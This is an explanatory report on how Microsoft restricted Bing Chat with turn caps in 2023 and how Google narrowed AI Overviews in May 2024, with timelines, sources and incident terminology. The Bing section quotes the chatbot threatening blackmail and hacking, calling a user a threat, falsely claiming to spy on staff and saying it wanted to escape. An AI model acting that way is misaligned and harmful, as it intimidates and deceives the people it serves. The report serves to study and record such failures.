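# Restricting an AI product instead of withdrawing it: Bing Chat's turn limits and Google's AI Overviews fixes

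## The two products, and the terms for what was done to them

A company whose AI product fails in public can restrict it instead of taking it offline. In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its chatbot, Bing Chat. In May 2024, Google limited when its search feature AI Overviews appears and what sources it uses. Both products stayed online. Anyone recording these changes or judging whether they worked needs to understand how each product works, because a limit that makes sense for a chatbot may do nothing for a search summary.

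Bing Chat was a chatbot inside Microsoft's search engine, running on technology from the AI company OpenAI. TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’* dates the start of its limited preview to 7 February 2023. Early users soon published alarming conversations. Some replies threatened users with blackmail, according to AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior*. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such cases, reports that the chatbot told a married New York Times reporter that he and his spouse did not love each other. A week and a half into the preview, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty per day.

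AI Overviews are short AI-written answers that Google places above the ordinary search results. In May 2024 Google announced that everyone in the United States would get them. Within about two weeks people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to eat rocks and to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In *AI Overviews*, its public account of the episode, Google said that many other screenshots were fake but accepted that these two failures were real. It restricted which searches produce an Overview and what material goes into one. The feature has since grown, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts its audience at 2.5 billion people a month.

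### How a chatbot session works

A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Microsoft's developer guide *Work with chat completions models* explains that the surrounding software therefore has to send the model a transcript of the conversation so far with every new question.

A turn is one user message together with the reply. For the first turn, the model's input consists of the developer's standing instructions and the user's message. For the second, it consists of the instructions, the first message, the first reply and the new message. By the fifth turn, the model is working from four earlier messages and its four replies to them, as well as the new question. Users don't see this resending and only notice that follow-up questions work. *Conversations*, a tutorial on these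 models, gives the example of a user who asks how many neutrons a hydrogen nucleus has, then types "What about the isotopes?" and gets an answer about isotopes of hydrogen.

Problems earlier in the transcript can also affect later replies. If a user coaxes one hostile reply out of the model, that reply becomes part of the input for the next one. Meanwhile the standing instructions stay the same length, so they make up a shrinking share of the text. Microsoft noticed something similar in its first week of testing. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive, or let users provoke replies outside its "designed tone". The company suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the person typing.

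Later research supports the general picture. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted significantly from their instructions in as few as eight rounds of conversation. The researchers hypothesized that instructions influence a model less as the conversation grows.

The topic of a conversation also matters, not only its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several kinds of topic and tracked the model's internal activity. The model stayed close to its usual assistant character when discussing coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The study tested different models from the one Microsoft ran in February 2023, so it doesn't establish a safe number of turns for Bing Chat. It does suggest that a turn cap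 is imprecise, because it stops a harmless coding chat at the same point as a conversation that is going wrong.

A session is the run of turns that the model still receives as input. Clearing it removes those turns, including any hostile replies, so the model processes the next message as if it were the first. Microsoft's developer guide describes limiting the number of turns and then clearing the messages as one way to manage long conversations, though it addresses a different problem, the limit on how much text a model can accept at once. The guide also describes deleting only the oldest messages, so that the conversation continues with the more recent turns in place.

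It matters that the conversation is fully cleared. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of long coding sessions, found that compacting the older context into a shorter form does not reliably undo drift. Ending a session does not always remove its text, either. In *Conversation state*, OpenAI describes stored conversations that a developer can resume in a later session or on another device. A turn cap would do much less in a product that worked this way, because the old text could return.

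Even clearing the whole conversation does not change the model. A user who could type the same long series of messages into a fresh session would give the model the same kind of input that led to its bad responses before.

### How an AI search summary works

A single search can produce a bad AI Overview, so a cap on conversation turns would be useless. Overviews can also appear without the user asking for them. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature that users cannot turn off, though users can choose a filter for plain web links after searching. Google therefore mostly controls how often people see an Overview.

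The system works in three steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. It decides whether to show an Overview at all. In *AI features and your website*, Google tells site owners that Overviews appear only when its systems judge that they add something to the ordinary results, and that often they do not appear. The share of searches on which one does appear is the trigger rate.
2. It retrieves web pages. In the present version the system can split one query into several related searches and collect results for each, as Google's Nikola Todorovic explained in an interview that Search Engine Journal reported.
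3. It writes an answer from what it has retrieved.

The rock advice involved all three. Almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious pages addressed the question. The system showed an Overview anyway. It retrieved a satirical piece that a geological software company had republished on its website and presented the joke as an answer. Google said the Overview "faithfully linked" to that page, but an answer that matches its source can still be terrible advice.

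The glue error came from the source, a discussion forum. Google also acknowledged that in a small number of cases the system misread the language of a web page, a failure of the third step.

These steps need separate measurements. The audit *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined when Overviews appear, how credible their sources are and whether the text agrees with those sources. To check agreement, the researchers split Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the page it cited. Of these, 4.1% contradicted or conflicted with the cited page, and another 7.0% had no counterpart in the source text the researchers could retrieve. Those figures cover only the writing step, so a recommendation of glue copied accurately from a forum would count as agreeing with its source.

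The ordinary results do not help much in checking the retrieval step either, because in the same audit 29.8% of the domains that Overviews cited did not appear in the first-page results shown with the Overview.

### Withdrawal, restriction and repair

Suppose a council finds a rotten beam under a small road bridge. It can close the bridge (a withdrawal), lower the weight limit (a restriction), or replace the beam (a repair). Lowering the limit lets cars keep crossing but leaves the rotten beam in place.

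For an AI product the terms have the following meanings:

- A withdrawal takes a product or feature out of use altogether, for a time or for good.
- A restriction leaves the product available but limits how long, by whom, on what topics or from what sources people can use it.
- A repair changes whatever produces the failure, so that the same input no longer leads to it.

Each of these terms needs an object, because "withdrawn" or "restricted" alone leaves the reader guessing what the word applies to. If Google had switched off AI Overviews entirely, it would have withdrawn that feature while Google Search continued. Switching Overviews off for one topic restricts the feature.

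It can be harder to tell a restriction from a repair from outside the company. A user who repeats the rock question and gets no Overview cannot tell whether Google improved the system's handling of satire or stopped it from answering such questions. The bad answer is gone in both cases, but only in the first has Google changed the part of the system that turned a joke into advice.

Companies have little reason to separate restrictions from repairs, and one announcement can mix them. Google's May 2024 post lists two kinds of restriction under one heading, "Improvements we've made": limits on when Overviews appear and limits on their use of satire and forum posts. Elsewhere the post mentions changes to the algorithms in response to misread web pages. Those changes would be repairs if they worked as Google intended. The post also mentions removing individual answers that broke Google's content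 policies, which is best treated as a very narrow restriction because it covers one answer at a time.

In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft announced the turn caps and told users to clear the context after each session. It also made other changes in those weeks. Fortune (2023) quoted a company statement that Microsoft had already "updated the service several times" in response to feedback. If Bing Chat behaved better afterwards, updates that Microsoft never described in detail may be part of the reason.

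### Incident, hazard and near miss

Those three terms describe what a company did. For what happened beforehand, the most widely shared vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which at least one AI system, through its development, its use or a malfunction, "directly or indirectly leads to" one or more of four kinds of harm:

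- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The difference is whether harm occurred, not how alarming the system's behaviour looked. A bizarre threat is therefore a hazard if it leaves its reader unharmed, while dull, plausible but wrong medical advice is an incident if somebody follows it and falls ill.

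Bing Chat and AI Overviews both produce text, so any harm they do will mostly come from what people feel, believe or do after reading it. The list covers several harms of this kind. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights, and financial loss under property.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by chance or because something stopped it, such as when an overloaded lorry cracks a bridge's deck but the bridge holds. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, includes both harms and "near harms", according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). An event can therefore have an entry there and still be only a hazard in the OECD's terms.

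Perset and Aranda called their definitions drafts, but the 2025 framework repeats both. The OECD also still sorts press reports into incidents and hazards, as in its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). The framework expressly gives no guidance on corrective action after an event, so a record of a restriction needs the further terms above.

The word "hazard" is ambiguous. In the OECD definition it can refer to an event, such as the lorry's crossing, but Perset and Aranda add that hazards include "elements of the design, training, and operating context" of an AI system, which are more like the rotten beam. For Bing Chat, the event is a conversation in which a user receives a threat, and the lasting source of danger is the model's tendency to go wrong in long sessions. From here on, "the cause" means the lasting source wherever the two could be confused.

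A restriction is meant to reduce exposure, meaning how often users meet the conditions under which the system fails. It can make failures rare without changing their cause. An entry that reads "hazard resolved" could mean that Bing Chat's threats have stopped, or that Microsoft has changed the model so that long conversations no longer produce them.

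## Establishing the facts: Bing Chat's limits in 2023

Before deciding which of those two things happened, a recorder needs to know when the hostile replies began, when Microsoft could have known about them, what it limited and when it loosened the limits. For Bing Chat, this sequence starts about eleven weeks before the launch.

### Complaints from the 2022 test

On 23 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot that Gupta called "Sidney". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) retells the exchange as Gupta posted it. The chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta warned it about a possible report to Microsoft, its reply included "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Gupta then mentioned sharing screenshots, and the chatbot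 answered that this was futile and that Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid".

Few people outside the forum seem to have noticed the thread until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, wrote about it on Mastodon. He added that the Microsoft representative who handled the complaint had no idea what was going on. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resembled the ones people were publishing by then. The original thread is no longer online, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy, which is the version to cite.

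The post proves that a complaint reached a Microsoft forum, but not that anyone working on Bing read it or that the chatbot in India ran on the same model as the one Microsoft launched in February. Microsoft's first answer was vague about the model. Spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* dates the test to some time between November and January, and places it in Indonesia as well as India. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft ran an old chat feature for years and tried newer models in it towards the end.

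A June 2024 New York Times article about a group of OpenAI insiders who accused the company of recklessness included an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division (Roose, 2024). OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" whose job was to review new models for major risks before public release. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

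Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this and said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he reversed himself and said Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version of the model" that became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial on a limited group of users.) He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

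Both versions of the article are still in circulation. The NZ Herald copy has only the denial, so anyone who relies on it will record a position that Microsoft has since retracted. The corrected version reports that Microsoft "confirmed Mr. Kokotajlo's allegations", but Shaw's statement, as the article gives it, covers only the model and the missing review, not how the board found out or whether the board failed to act. Since the early GPT-4 supplied only some of the results in a small trial, nobody outside Microsoft can say whether it generated the replies that Gupta received.

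Microsoft may have had another warning. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses if it built the early model into Bing. Microsoft (2023) wrote in April that it had already worked with GPT-4 "for months" when OpenAI released it publicly in March.

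The evidence therefore indicates that in 2022 there was a public complaint about very similar behaviour, and that an early version of GPT-4 was tested on a small scale in India without prior board review. It does not establish whether the two were linked.

### What the chatbot wrote in February 2023

Bing Chat entered limited preview on 7 February with no cap on turns per session or per day, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* notes. The best-known exchanges all became public within the next ten days.

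One exchange began when a user asked where to see the new Avatar film, which had been in cinemas since December 2022. Bing Chat insisted that the film had not come out yet. When the user objected, it argued that the year was still 2022, according to Silicon Republic's description of the screenshots. The chatbot then suggested ways for the user to make amends. Fortune (2023) quoted the last suggestion on 14 February: "End this conversation, and start a new one with a better attitude." Three days later, Microsoft introduced a cap that made every user start a new conversation after a set number of turns.

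Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential list of rules, and posted a screenshot. Five days later he asked it what it knew about him. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), it correctly listed publicly available personal details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It also wrote that it did not want to harm him, but did not want him to harm it either, and ended the message with a smiley face.

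Bing Chat threatened to blackmail Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor. It wrote, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you," and made similar threats before deleting its messages. It also told a journalist from The Verge, without evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams.

Kevin Roose, who would report on the India test the following year, was the New York Times reporter whose marriage the chatbot called loveless. In their conversation, it gave its name as Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, and repeatedly told him it loved him. The Times published his account on 16 February, according to the dates in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024), one day after Microsoft first explained the problem and one day before it capped conversations.

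The evidence for these exchanges varies. Screenshots are easy to fake, and Silicon Republic warned that shared conversations were difficult to confirm. Lazar posted a screen recording, which is stronger evidence, and several journalists had their own conversations with Bing Chat. When Fortune showed Microsoft some of the replies, the spokesperson did not dispute them and said only that the company expected the system to make mistakes during the preview.

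The press accounts are much less informative about how many turns passed before each conversation went wrong, which a recorder badly needs to know because Microsoft's whole explanation depends on length. Von Hagen's question about himself was simple enough to be the first message of a session. The reply included a complaint about his attempts to "expose my secrets", so it may have drawn on web pages about what he had posted. If so, the search results mattered more than the length of the chat. Time does not report how long that session was, so an entry should record the length as "unknown" rather than assume 15 turns or more.

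### Microsoft's explanations

Microsoft gave its first account on 15 February, in the post on its first week of testing, where it blamed sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that the model could become confused about the question, and thought it might add a tool that let users refresh the context or start from scratch. It also suggested that the model could mirror the user's tone, and was looking at "more fine-tuned control" to address this. Microsoft played down the mirroring, calling it a "non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting" that most users would never run into. The post also reported that 71% of ratings on the AI-written answers were favourable. It mentioned neither threats nor declarations of love, only repetitive or unhelpful replies and a "style we didn't intend".

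Mirroring a user's tone is a reasonable explanation for why the chatbot was abusive to users who goaded it. It is less clear how mirroring would explain why it told a reporter that it loved him.

Within a week, Microsoft had stopped mentioning the second cause. When it announced the cap on 17 February, it wrote only that very long sessions can confuse the model. In its 21 February post, *The new Bing and Edge*, it again referred to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had caused confusion. On the same day Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search and AI, wrote that this confusion leads to answers that are less accurate "or in a tone that we did not intend", as Mollman quotes him. Microsoft had earlier given a separate cause for the unwanted tone, but Ribas now presented it as a result of the confusion.

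Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, gave a further explanation on Twitter on 18 February, in reply to someone who had raised the problems with asking Bing Chat about itself. He said that it has no "self" and that Microsoft had given it no backstory, so it "hallucinates wildly" on the subject and is easily led by anything earlier in the conversation. OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023) collects his replies.

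That explanation concerns a topic, so it would apply in a short session too. A low enough turn cap prevents the failure if length alone confuses the model. But a few turns may be enough to cause it if the model also copies a hostile user, or makes things up whenever someone asks who it is. A record should give all of these explanations with their dates, since the latest and simplest one also best fits the remedy Microsoft had chosen.

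Microsoft also maintained that it could not have found the problem privately. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". In its 21 February post, the company made the milder claim that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Gupta's complaint does not refute this, because it came from a member of the public, not a laboratory, but it shows that a user had told Microsoft about replies like these before February 2023.

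### The cap of 17 February

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and quickly withdrew it after it began answering users with racist and sexist messages. With Bing Chat, however, the company wanted to continue public testing. It wrote that it was running the preview to find atypical uses, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for showing such tools to the world "early, while still somewhat broken", as Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reports.

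On Friday 17 February, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns a session and 50 a day. After the fifth turn, the chatbot stopped and displayed a message, which *PCMag* recorded and *Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day* repeats: "I've reached my limit, will you hit 'New topic,' please?" Users could clear the context by clicking a broom icon beside the search box.

The new cap of 5 turns was a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble two days earlier. Microsoft published no test showing that 5 turns were safe and 10 were not. It instead gave evidence that the cap would inconvenience few users, saying that the "vast majority" found their answers within 5 turns and that "only ~1% of chat conversations have 50+ messages".

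That percentage covers only conversations at least five times as long as the new five-turn limit, since 50 messages make 25 turns at two messages to a turn. (If Microsoft counted only users' messages, 50 messages would mean 50 turns, ten times the limit.) It leaves out conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which also exceeded the limit, so it is not the share of conversations that the cap cut short.

Microsoft's figure of about 1% covers only conversations with 50 or more messages (25 turns), so it can't be used to work out how many conversations a cap of 5 turns would have cut off. Of 1,000 conversations from before the cap, about 10 would have been that long. If another 50 had run to between 6 and 24 turns, the cap would have cut off 60 conversations, or 6%. If 400 had fallen in that range, it would have cut off 410, or 41%.

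The "vast majority" claim narrows this down less than it seems to, because it is about people who found an answer, and a person can find an answer on the second turn and keep talking. Two days earlier, Microsoft had noticed that some people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", where there may be no answer to find. The "~1%" figure covers conversations of 50 or more messages, so it doesn't show how often users reached 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft had described problems. Fifteen questions with their replies come to only 30 messages. Microsoft's post does not give the share of sessions that ran longer than 5 turns before 17 February, which would settle the matter.

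There is some indirect evidence that the cap hindered users. By 21 February, Microsoft was reporting feedback from "many of you" who wanted longer chats back.

### How Microsoft loosened the cap

Microsoft first raised the cap four days after imposing it, and made further increases through the spring. It announced some in blog posts and others in its executives' tweets, so several dates come from the technology press.

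Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) dates the rise to 100 turns a day to 24 February. An update that Microsoft published the week after its 21 February post still gave the limit for a single conversation as six turns. It is unclear when that limit rose to eight, and the increase is known because of a fault. The limit dropped back to six on 6 March, and users complained. OnMSFT's *Microsoft pushes Bing Chat's daily turn limit to 120* (2023) quotes Parakhin's reply the next day that this was a "regression" and that the normal depth was eight. Someone working only from user reports could easily have recorded this software error as a deliberate cut.

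Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi announced the next step on 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023). The later March dates come from *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, an article that Huculak (2023) updated as the limits rose. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes the last March step as a test, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, acknowledged it. The June figures come from a tweet by Ribas included in Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

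| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | no cap | no cap | Windows Central |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin; Microsoft |
| by 7 March | 8 | 120 | OnMSFT |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 | Huculak |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | Huculak |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

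Both limits grew sixfold in fifteen weeks. The session limit reached 15 turns on 14 March, the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, and exceeded it eleven days later. Without a dated source for later changes, a writer can say that Bing Chat was "still capped at 30 turns per session and 300 per day on 1 June 2023", but saying the limits were later "lifted" would be a guess.

The table counts turns in both columns, as Microsoft did when it introduced the cap. Press reports often confused turns with sessions. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* gave the original limit as 50 chat *sessions* a day with five turns in each, which would allow 250 turns a day, five times the real figure. Huculak's "200 sessions per day" at 20 turns each would allow 4,000 turns, when the limit was 200. Microsoft's staff added to the confusion by often writing "chats" when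 they meant turns. The 21 February post has "60 total chats per day", and Mehdi's tweet has "10 chats per session".

On 21 February Microsoft wrote that once the daily limit rose to 100, users' normal searches would no longer count against their chat totals, as they evidently had until then. People who also used Bing for ordinary searches therefore gained more than 40 chats a day when the limit rose from 60 to 100.

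Microsoft gave only general reasons for loosening the limits. Parakhin tweeted on 7 March that the higher limit "seems to be holding up fine", and Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience" in his own tweet. Neither included a failure rate. The later section on what the limits contained discusses whether the chatbot behaved better in longer sessions.

### What else changed in the same weeks

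Microsoft publicised the turn cap most, but it also made other changes to the chatbot in February and March, some of them directly relevant to the published failures.

- **Refusals.** By the week after the cap, Bing Chat was declining to talk about itself. It would answer with a version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". Tom's Hardware got this reply to "Who is Sydney?", to "What is Bing Chat?" and even to "How are you?". This was a second restriction, by topic, and Microsoft's posts of 17 and 21 February do not mention it.
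- **Response tagging.** On 18 February Parakhin promised a new tagging system for responses that would make Bing "less confused in longer conversations". He did not explain how it worked. According to gHacks, the model sometimes could not tell its own answers, search results and users' questions apart, and labels on each would be a natural remedy. Parakhin expected the update on 23 February, along with a larger context size, meaning that the model could take in more text at once. His tweet establishes a plan, and a recorder would need something later to show that Microsoft kept to it.
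- **Tone settings.** Microsoft announced on 21 February that it would test a choice of tones, and the option had arrived by the following week's update. "Precise" gave shorter answers focused on search, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" sat in between.
- **Less defensive replies.** In that same update Microsoft reported that it had improved behaviours that had constrained responses unnecessarily or made them "appear defensive or adversarial". It gave no examples and did not describe what it had changed.
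- **A turn counter.** Each reply now showed how far along the session was, with a stoplight as a warning. This changed what users could see and, as far as Microsoft described it, nothing about how the model produced its answers.

The tagging system, if it worked, was a repair, since it addressed the confusion that Microsoft blamed for the failures. The refusals, by contrast, were a restriction. They stopped users from asking the chatbot about Sydney at any point in a conversation, including the first turn, where a turn cap has no effect. Several of the most notorious exchanges involved Sydney, so a drop in alarming screenshots after 17 February could have come from the refusals as easily as from the shorter sessions.

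The number of users was also changing. In the two weeks before its update, Microsoft had added the preview to the Bing and Edge mobile apps and built the chatbot into Skype, and Parakhin had spoken of a major increase in availability. More people were having shorter conversations, so a simple count of complaints before and after the cap would compare different groups of users as well as different limits.

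## Establishing the facts: the narrowing of AI Overviews in May 2024

Bing Chat's threats became public while Microsoft was still running a limited preview, whereas AI Overviews failed after Google had finished its trial. For a year, Google had offered AI summaries to volunteers in Search Labs, its programme for experimental features, under the name Search Generative Experience. It launched AI Overviews generally on 14 May 2024. That day Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) that hundreds of millions of people would have access that week and over a billion by the end of the year. Sixteen days later, she wrote the post explaining what had gone wrong.

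### From the launch to Google's explanation

Reports of wrong answers emerged within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024). By 23 May the press was covering them, and the technology blogger Gruber (2024) quoted an AI Overview's advice on eating rocks.

On Friday 24 May Google told reporters that it was taking "swift action" against answers that broke its content policies. It added that many of the other examples came from uncommon searches and that some were fake. It published a fuller explanation in a post on Thursday 30 May. *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (O'Brien, 2024) dates the post to the next day, but Quartz and SiliconANGLE give the Thursday.

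Google had begun making changes before it described them. On 24 May, a Google representative said that some broader improvements had "already started to roll out" (deHahn, 2024, *Google takes down incorrect AI answer*). Business Insider reported that some of the stranger answers were disappearing after people shared them. Platformer's reporter confirmed that the system was telling people to eat one to three rocks a day, but the advice had gone by the time he published (*Google's AI search setback*).

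Microsoft's turn cap took effect on a single announced day, but for Google's restriction we know only that the company was making changes by 24 May and described some of them in a post on 30 May. Comparing the weeks before and after that post would therefore count some of the changed period as "before".

### Three wrong answers and where they came from

The rocks answer came from a satirical article in The Onion, which claimed that geologists at the University of California, Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock a day. ResFrac, the geological software company, had reposted the article because its photo showed a geophysicist who advised the company. Google's system cited the repost, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), three years later.

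The joke described rocks as a source of vitamins and minerals "critical to digestive health". The answer that Gruber copied credited Berkeley geologists and gave the same reason in nearly the same words. It then warned that pebbles could get stuck in the large intestine, a point missing from ResFrac's repost. The system had apparently combined the joke with something more sensible, and it answered despite the contradiction.

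Removing The Onion from Google's news sources would not have caught ResFrac's copy, which did not name The Onion until the company added a note in May 2024. Platformer suggested that this step alone could get Google a long way. At least one other answer also came from The Onion. When asked what colour highlighters the CIA uses, the system replied "black", which The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traced to a joke from 2005.

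The glue answer came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* identified the commenter, whose username is in the headline. The comment recommended an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to make pizza sauce tackier. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes its next line, which promised "a little unique flavor". The Overview, as 404 Media quotes it, included the quantity and the reason but omitted the line about flavor, which showed the comment was a joke.

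Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year under a data-sharing agreement, so using fewer forum posts meant using less of the content it was paying for. Platformer also pointed out that plenty of people want to know how to keep cheese on a pizza, contrary to Google's talk of uncommon queries, and that the old search engine handled the question well enough.

The third error had respectable sources. When people asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, the system answered, "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama." Obama is a Christian, and the claim is an old conspiracy theory. deHahn found that the Overview cited a Wikipedia page that mentions the theory and a chapter in an Oxford University Press book, "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that the chapter discussed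 the false claim without making it. Her comments appear in *Cats on the moon?*, The Independent's copy of the agency's report.

deHahn's newspaper, The National, reproduced the Obama answer and then entered the same question without its question mark. The system now answered correctly that there had been no Muslim president. So one character may have been enough to change the answer, although the system's randomness could also explain the difference.

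Google's explanation covers all three errors. Google wrote in its post that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, because they show only information that top web results support. It blamed misread queries, misread web pages and a shortage of good material. Some outsiders doubted this explanation. When an Associated Press reporter asked whether cats had been on the moon, Google answered that Neil Armstrong's "small step" was a cat's. The AP did not name a web page behind that answer, so the model may have invented it or picked up a joke that nobody traced.

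Search Engine Roundtable collected reactions from search specialists, including Rich Sanger, who pointed to a Google patent. By his reading, the model sometimes writes an answer from its training data before looking for pages to support it. A patent doesn't prove that the product worked this way in May 2024. If it did, limits on sources could not prevent every false answer, because the model would have written some of them before looking at any source.

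### Telling real answers from faked screenshots

Google's post mentions fake screenshots on three subjects: leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. "Those AI Overviews never appeared," it states.

The dog screenshot was fake, but it spread widely and a news agency treated the answer in it as real. Know Your Meme traces it to an X user who posted it on 23 May and received over 51,000 likes within a day. The supposed Overview said it was always safe to leave a dog in a hot car and mentioned the Beatles. An AFP photo caption, which Briefly's *Google tweaking AI Overview after search result gaffes* reproduces, then listed the dog question among those that had produced "blatantly off-target responses".

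The depression screenshot showed a recommendation to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) originally treated it as real and was corrected on 24 May. Quartz quoted Google's denial but, in the same article, still described the recommendation as something AI Overviews had suggested.

Google advised anyone who came across these screenshots to run the search themselves. Anyone recording these incidents should do so, but failing to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that the screenshot is fake. 9to5Google noted that the same search made twice often produces a differently worded Overview. Results can also vary by user and location, and Google had already been removing real answers for about a week when it gave this advice. Different wording doesn't prove that a screenshot is fake either. In Fortune (2024), the system tells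 people to "mix" glue into the sauce, while in 404 Media it tells them to "add" it, and Google accepts that the glue answer was real.

Better checks are available:

1. Copy the query exactly, including its punctuation, and note the date, the location and whether the account had joined Search Labs.
2. Open any page that the screenshot cites and compare the wording. This supports the rocks and glue answers, though someone making a fake could cite a real page as well.
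3. Look for a second person who got the answer first-hand, as The National did for Obama and Platformer did for rocks.
4. Look for a statement from Google about that particular answer, and for later corrections to the articles that reported it.

Google's denials deserve some weight, because the company can check its own records and admitted to several embarrassing answers the same week. But it also had an interest in denying the most dangerous ones. Unless somebody can show they reproduced the dog answer, "denied by Google, not independently reproduced" is a more accurate entry than "proved fake".

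In its post, Google neither confirmed nor denied many of the screenshots, including one described by The New York Times. In that screenshot, the AI Overview told users in bold type to clean a washing machine with bleach and vinegar, which can produce chlorine gas when mixed, while smaller type said to use one and then the other. Anyone recording this answer should mark it as unconfirmed.

### What Google changed

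In its post of 30 May, Google referred to "more than a dozen technical improvements" and listed what it called a sample. The table below lists that sample and two measures Google described outside it, and labels each change by the part of the system it acts on.

| Announced change | Acts on | Kind | Error it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection of nonsensical queries | whether an Overview appears | restriction | rocks |
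| Less satire and humour | which sources it may use | restriction | rocks |
| Less user-generated content where it could give misleading advice | which sources it may use | restriction | glue |
| Added limits for queries where Overviews were less helpful | whether an Overview appears | restriction | none named |
| Further limits for health | whether an Overview appears | restriction | none named |
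| Removal of answers that broke content policies | single answers | very narrow restriction | Obama |
| Algorithm changes for misread web pages | how the system reads and writes | repair, if they worked | possibly Obama |

In the post's list of improvements, Google also says it aims not to show Overviews for hard news. It presents this as a safeguard already in place, so it should not count as one of the May 2024 changes.

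Only the last row might describe a repair, and it is also the vaguest. Google wrote that it had dealt with misread pages "either through improvements to our algorithms" or by removing answers, without saying which remedy it used for which error. For the Obama answer, there is definite evidence only of a removal, because Google told The National that the answer had violated its policies and that it had taken the answer down. O'Brien calls this an immediate fix to prevent a repeat, but removing one answer would not stop the system from misreading another book chapter with a false claim in its title.

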